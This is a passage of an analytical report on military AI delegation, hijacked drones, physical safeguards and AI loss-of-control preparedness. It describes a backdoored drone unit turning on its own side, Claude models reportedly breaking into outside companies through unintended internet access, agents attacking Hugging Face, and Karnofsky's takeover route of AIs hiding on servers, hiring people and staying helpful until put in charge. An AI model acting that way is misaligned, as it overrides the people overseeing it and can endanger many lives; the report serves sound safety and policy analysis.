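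On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to be public. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter how he would protect American troops if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they would also give officials a chance each year to loosen the rules slightly.

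Congress may write some of these requirements into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to stop each weapon, manual control as a fail-safe and records of why the software chose a target. It would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, though not to choose nuclear targets. The draft relies on the Pentagon's test office to check that weapons work against a determined enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

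### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute over Claude was partly about who may set limits beyond those in the law. The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use", but no American law bans autonomous weapons and the directive is under revision, so it is hard to tell from that demand how much human control the Pentagon will require next year.

Two courts reached opposite results on Anthropic's status as a supply-chain risk, but they ruled on designations with different legal bases. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, thought the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with the company after calling it a danger were inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage. After losing in the appeals court, Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply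 chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The case also produced evidence on whether a supplier could interfere with a military system from outside. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a forum post about the case, describes testimony from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business. He testified that Claude ran on an isolated network with no remote access or kill switch, and that Anthropic could not update it without the Pentagon's knowledge and action. Ramasamy has an obvious interest in the outcome, though he spoke under oath. If he is right, the Pentagon had little reason to fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off during a war. His testimony does not settle whether the model might refuse a task because of its training.

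Both sides wanted AI to stay under human control. Hegseth rejects models that limit lawful military use because he wants them to follow the chain of command, and Anthropic wanted a person to remain responsible for lethal force. But the outcome of their dispute affects how quickly the military delegates to AI. Other suppliers have seen what can happen to a company that refuses, so they are less likely to insist on limits of their own.

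### What Washington and Beijing left unwritten

An agreement between rivals could remove the fear that restraint means falling behind. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

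The two countries have made a written commitment before. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting. That promise was narrower, and it was easy to make because neither country wanted to give the decision to a machine. Bessent's version would cover far more, including weapons that both countries are developing. Without a written text, nobody knows whether an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target counts as "involved".

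Even a written promise would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for approval may depend on one line of software that its owner can change after they leave. There is also no physical trace of whether an officer thinks before approving. The UN talks face another obstacle because the forum that has discussed autonomous weapons for a decade works by consensus. The General Assembly, which does not need consensus, voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold additional consultations. A large majority can therefore keep discussions going, but it cannot bind the United States, Russia or China, whose weapons matter most.

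Spoken promises still give officials a reason to ask awkward questions about a new weapon, and they could become the basis for a written agreement. But they do little to reassure a general who has to judge whether the enemy's missile defences still need human approval to fire.

### One malfunction from disaster

If rules don't stop authority from moving to software, the danger may grow without any visible failure. Stix and colleagues call the result a state of vulnerability, in which an AI system has, or could gain on its own, enough capability, access and permission to cause a loss of control when something goes wrong. They distinguish access, such as a data link to the drones, from permission, such as being allowed to send a launch order over that link.

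The planning agent at headquarters could gain the power to launch drones in small steps. It starts with permission to read reports and propose targets. Staff then connect it to the drone network so it can check which drones have charged batteries. During heavy jamming, they let it send routine orders, and later they let it launch drones if no officer responds within a minute. A different officer may have approved each of these four steps for a good reason, and none may have considered all four together.

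Suppose the agent handles 500 proposals a day, about the pace of Maven in the war with Iran, and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000, or once every 20 days. If officers check its work and catch nine out of ten mistakes, a bad order goes out about once every 200 days. If the agent sends its orders directly, one goes out every 20 days, even though the agent is no less reliable. If it also directs forty units instead of one, a single mistake could send 2,400 drones to the wrong place.

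Stix and colleagues argue that the state of vulnerability could be exposed by misalignment or by an ordinary malfunction, which could occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem completely. Gradual delegation can therefore end in an abrupt failure without an intelligence explosion or a scheming AI. Before the failure, the army may have seen only a long period of good performance, which its officers will probably take as a reason to delegate more.

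Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that society would never face a threat of this kind. That conclusion comes from a theoretical model, and it has no time limit. Even a small risk becomes large if it lasts long enough. With a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure each year, the chance of at least one is:

- over three years: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3 per cent
- over a century: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

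The annual figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one, which would also change as armies gave their systems more access. The calculation still shows how a catastrophe could be likely in the long run but unlikely before the end of 2029.

They advise giving each system only the access and permissions its task requires, and doing so indefinitely, because they expect the vulnerability to last. Armies would find this harder than most organisations. A company can usually take a few days to decide whether an agent needs a new permission, but a headquarters under attack may grant it within minutes and forget to withdraw it afterwards.

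## Physical limits and safeguards against a hijacked force

An AI agent mistakenly given too many permissions could order sixty drones to attack their own side, but it could not recharge their batteries afterwards. If Dubber and Lazar are right to compare a single rogue platform to an industrial accident, such supply limits would keep the disaster local, however capable the software.

### A hijacked drone unit, hour by hour

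Suppose an enemy has planted a backdoor in the drone unit's recognition software, and at 6 a.m. the software starts classifying the unit's own battalion as hostile. Each drone can fly for 25 minutes at 60 kilometres an hour, so it cannot reach anything more than 25 kilometres away. The unit's twelve soldiers have twelve drones in the air. The software cannot launch the other 48, which are in crates without batteries or explosive charges.

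The twelve drones turn back and hit the dugout, some vehicles and a fuel store. By 6.25 a.m. all of them have exploded, crashed or run out of power. The surviving pilots probably blame jamming, because they deal with it every day, and may launch replacements, which could double the losses. By 7 a.m. someone has recognised the unit's own drones in the wreckage, and a phone call grounds the rest.

After that the enemy has nothing left to attack with, because the spare batteries and charges, and the people who would have to fit them, are on the battalion's side of the front. To give the drones new orders, the enemy would need a radio link, which the battalion could jam or trace. The battalion's troops also have nets and shotguns, since they face enemy drones every day. The battalion may have lost dozens of soldiers by evening, but the attack ended early that morning.

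The battalion also has no drones it can trust, which may matter more than the explosions. An enemy army could send infantry to take the trenches at 6.30, so it only needs the hijacking to last until the assault begins. A misaligned AI agent with no troops could not follow up with an assault.

### Weapons that carry more with them

Larger weapons last longer. The figures below are approximate and assume that nobody refuels, repairs or reloads the weapon.

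| Weapon | How long it can keep going | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone | Under half an hour | It carries one small charge |
| Shahed attack drone | 11 hours | It carries one larger charge |
| MQ-9 Reaper drone | 27 hours | A ground crew has to replace its few missiles and bombs |
| American destroyer | Nine days at 20 knots | Crews normally reload its 90 or so missile tubes in port, and the 300 people aboard can cut the power |
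| Intercontinental ballistic missile | A flight of half an hour | Nothing, after launch |

Supply hardly matters for a ballistic missile because it does all its damage in one flight and needs no maintenance on the way. Dubber and Lazar answer that states can fit strategic weapons with physical controls and human overrides. The case for a limited disaster with these weapons therefore depends on engineered barriers to launch, each of which can fail.

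### Isolated networks and signed orders

Separating a military network from the internet keeps out online intruders only until someone carries malicious code into it. In 2008 someone plugged an infected USB drive into an American military laptop in the Middle East, and the code spread through US Central Command's classified and unclassified networks.

A network may also have a connection that its owners don't know about. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an opinion article on the congressman's website, reports that Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests after the attack on Hugging Face and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had broken into outside companies. A contractor had left the models with internet access they were not supposed to have, so they reached the companies without breaking out of anything.

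Authenticated commands protect a weapon even when an intruder can reach it. The sender's computer uses a secret key to calculate a code for each order, and the weapon ignores any order whose code is wrong. A typical key is 128 bits long, so the number of possible keys is:

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

Nobody will guess a valid code, but an enemy can steal the key used to make one or take over the computer that holds the key. If the planning agent at headquarters has permission to launch drones, any bad orders it sends will also carry valid codes. A valid code is good evidence of which computer sent an order but doesn't show that a lawful operator wanted it.

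### Arming steps and nuclear locks

Software cannot pull out a safety pin, and the fuze in an artillery shell stays safe until it detects the force of firing and the spin of flight, so a hacker cannot set off a shell in its crate. These safeguards protect crews before launch, but not once an armed drone is in the air. Soldiers under fire may also weaken them by preparing charges in advance to save time, and the workshops that adapt cheap drones often use much simpler fuzes.

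Several arming steps can also fail together. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The break-up triggered much of the arming sequence on one of them. Parker Jones, a government weapons engineer, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered code locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. A crew cannot arm such a weapon without the code, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The locks are a strong barrier against thieves and hackers but a weak one against a false warning, because a president who believes that missiles are on their way can release the real codes.

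Not every state has wanted such locks. The BBC reported in 2007 that until 1998 British airmen armed their nuclear bombs with a key like one for a bicycle lock, and that British submarine crews do not need a code from London to fire. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the problem the always/never dilemma, because a nuclear weapon must always work when a country's leaders order it to and never work otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it can also block an authorized launch if an enemy kills the people who know the code.

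### Boundaries and lost signals

A geographic limit, or geofence, stops a drone from flying or arming outside a permitted area. It depends on accurate position data, so an enemy who spoofs satellite navigation can defeat it without altering the software. A geofence that protected friendly trenches would also have to store their locations, which the enemy could read from any drone it captured. Users can also remove limits. Both sides in Ukraine have flown commercial drones with software altered to remove the manufacturer's restrictions.

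Many drones land, return home or disarm when they lose their operator's signal, which prevents them from fighting on when nobody can recall them. But this also lets anyone with a jammer stop them, as the Ukrainian unit near Kyiv did when it kept Russian drones circling until they ran out of fuel. If a drone keeps operating without a signal, neither the enemy nor its operator can stop it by cutting the signal.

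A time limit is a compromise. If a drone may continue for five minutes without a signal, it can still travel:

60 km/h × 5 ÷ 60 = 5 km

That is enough to finish most attacks despite jamming, and to reach a dugout a few kilometres behind the front. The idea is older than electronics. A 1907 treaty requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after those who laid them lose control of them. Some modern American mines destroy themselves after a set time, and if that fails, they stop working when the battery dies. A dying battery is a particularly good safeguard because it needs no signal that an enemy could block or fake.

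People can lift nearly all of these barriers, and commanders in a hurry often have good reasons to. Stix and colleagues warn that a highly advanced AI system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access and permissions. An agent could get the time limit lifted without hacking it if it convinced commanders that the limit was causing deaths.

### One flaw in ten systems

Suppose a force has ten weapon systems, and an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of subverting each one. If the systems have nothing in common, the chance that all ten fall is:

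0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

If an enemy has an independent 10 per cent chance of corrupting each of a force's ten systems, the chance that it corrupts all ten is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one component, and the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting it, that chance rises to 10 per cent. The force loses one system on average in both cases, but sharing the component makes total loss a billion times more likely.

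Even a little sharing makes total loss far more likely than it is for independent systems. Engineers who assess nuclear power stations estimate what share of a component's failures would also hit its duplicates. If that share were 5 per cent here, the chance of losing all ten systems would be about:

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

A common-mode failure could also affect many drone units like the hijacked one at once. If 500 such units had installed the same corrupted update, 6,000 drones would turn back in the same half hour. Their batteries would still run out just as soon, but no neighbouring battalion would have working drones to replace them. Supply limits how long an attack lasts and how far each weapon can go, but not how many units the attack hits at once, which is why Dubber and Lazar's comparison holds only for a single platform.

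An army can reduce the danger of a bad update by installing each one on a tenth of its drones and waiting a week before updating the rest. It would then catch a fault that appears within the week, but not a backdoor triggered later.

### How much real forces share

Military units probably rely on shared systems most for communications. On 24 July 2025 Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian units rely on for drone video and messages, failed worldwide for about two and a half hours because of a fault in its own software. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said it was down along the entire front. The fault gave nobody control of the network, but it affected every unit at once.

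Headquarters software is also becoming more uniform. One targeting system, Maven, serves much of the American military, and staff in every service can use the same few commercial language models through GenAI.mil. Weapons vary more. Armies field guns and missiles of many ages, and Ukraine buys drones from hundreds of makers, but many of those makers use the same free flight-control software and the same Chinese parts. Standard equipment is cheaper to buy, repair and train people on, so an army that wanted every drone to be different would have far fewer of them.

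An attacker who reaches many systems may not be able to direct them all. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds, a program for managing computer networks. About 18,000 customers installed it, but US officials concluded that the intruders then broke into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Exploiting each network took skilled work, so the intruders had to choose which ones to pursue. AI agents that can do this work cheaply would let intruders exploit more of the networks they reach.

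In real forces, therefore, older weapons most closely resemble ten independent systems, while networks most closely resemble one shared component. The worst combination is a shared network that sends valid orders to many different weapons, because variety among the weapons then gives no protection.

### RAND's study of extinction

Even if all of an army's weapons were turned against it, they would fall far short of ending humanity. In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a study of whether AI could cause human extinction by any means. He describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and examined whether it could, using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

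They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too scattered. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and burning the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would survive and might rebuild. This is evidence against nuclear winter as a route to strict loss of control.

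A nuclear war could be catastrophic without causing human extinction, though. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. The prospect of survivors should not reassure an operator deciding whether to connect an AI model to nuclear command.

The team did find possible routes to extinction outside the military, through engineered pathogens or the secret industrial production of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide. An ordinary pandemic would not be enough, since a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Vermeer thinks neither route could lead to extinction by accident. An AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved,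 the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without people.

The hijacked drones fail the last of these tests within half an hour. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI which already ruled over people would not need to hurry. It could order one group to kill another, or have a few people make weapons under a pretext. That is a fair criticism of a study that concentrates on how to kill everyone, but it assumes that the AI has already gained control, which supply limits and safeguards make harder to gain.

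### Winning without an army

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity through numbers. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI, perhaps around 2036, could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves.

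These copies would start without weapons. Karnofsky suggests that they could earn money, break into computers, and win over or threaten people who would rent property and servers for them. They might also use a company's own servers while appearing to do its work. While hidden this way, they could build a base, research weapons and manufacture robots, until attacking them looked too dangerous. Because the base would officially belong to people, the authorities might struggle to recognise it.

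Drones need people to bring them batteries, which could limit a hijacked force. The best reply to this argument is that an AI with money can hire people, and most of them need not know who they work for. An army's own supply clerks would also keep delivering as long as the orders looked normal. The hijacked unit stopped launching drones only because someone noticed what the drones were doing.

Karnofsky's argument depends on a large assumption, that AI systems everywhere coordinate to overthrow humanity. He leaves the reasons they might do so for later essays. The objection that rival AIs would keep one another in check is weak under that assumption but stronger without it. By July 2025 Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, and in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would lie in getting AIs at different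 companies to coordinate. He also thought that responsible companies could use their own AIs to detect and counter rogue ones.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face without any human telling them to cooperate, but nearly all ran on one company's models, and another company's AI-based monitoring helped catch them. The agents also didn't try to buy property or hire anyone. Building a base takes months or years, during which server owners, banks and landlords might notice something. An AI could avoid that risk by staying helpful until people put it in charge, which Karnofsky thinks could work. Neither batteries nor locks would then stop it.

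### Preparing to regain control

If prevention fails, somebody has to notice and respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. OpenAI's staff faced this problem in June 2026, when they traced an alarm to a hacking test and let the test continue. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of many resources before anyone detects it. They recommend agreed procedures for raising the alarm, regular drills and protection for whistleblowers.

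RAND has also rehearsed such an emergency in four two-hour exercises (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). About 50 participants, some of them current or former senior officials, played the president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on drones, robots, driverless cars and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and have begun to take over factories.

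The participants found they could not choose a response without knowing who was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for war over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to close down networks, and they could hardly do both. They also thought the government was poorly able to shut down such machines, and some wanted physical switches built in. The scenario's premise was that the agents had spread worldwide, so the exercises are evidence about how officials would respond, not about how likely the event is.

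Drastic remedies look worse still. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers exploding nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys the electronics an AI runs on. He estimates that a strong pulse over a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions:

15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² per explosion = 150

A windowless building with metal walls would weaken an electromagnetic pulse tenfold, and other nuclear states might mistake the nuclear explosions used to create the pulse for an attack. Shutting down the internet would cripple the people fighting the AI and probably miss parts of the network. A second AI sent to hunt the first might also escape control. Vermeer concludes that none of these options is reliable and that prevention matters most.

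He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but these are the ones that suit a hijacked force. An army has a great advantage over the officials in the exercise because it owns its weapons, knows roughly where they are and can order people to disconnect them. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Most military hijackings would be much less serious than either, provided units had practised working without the affected system.

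Governments have started to plan. China issued a guide to security emergencies in generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have played cabinet ministers in exercises like RAND's. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier AI companies to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency.

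An AI company might not be able to shut down the military's copy of its model. If Anthropic's testimony about the Pentagon's isolated network is accurate, the isolation that keeps out hackers would also block the company's shutdown command, so the military would need its own switch. A switch that works by radio or over a network gives an enemy another target, since anyone who stole its key could ground every drone in the army on the morning of an attack. A switch on the machine avoids that danger, but someone has to be close enough to reach it.
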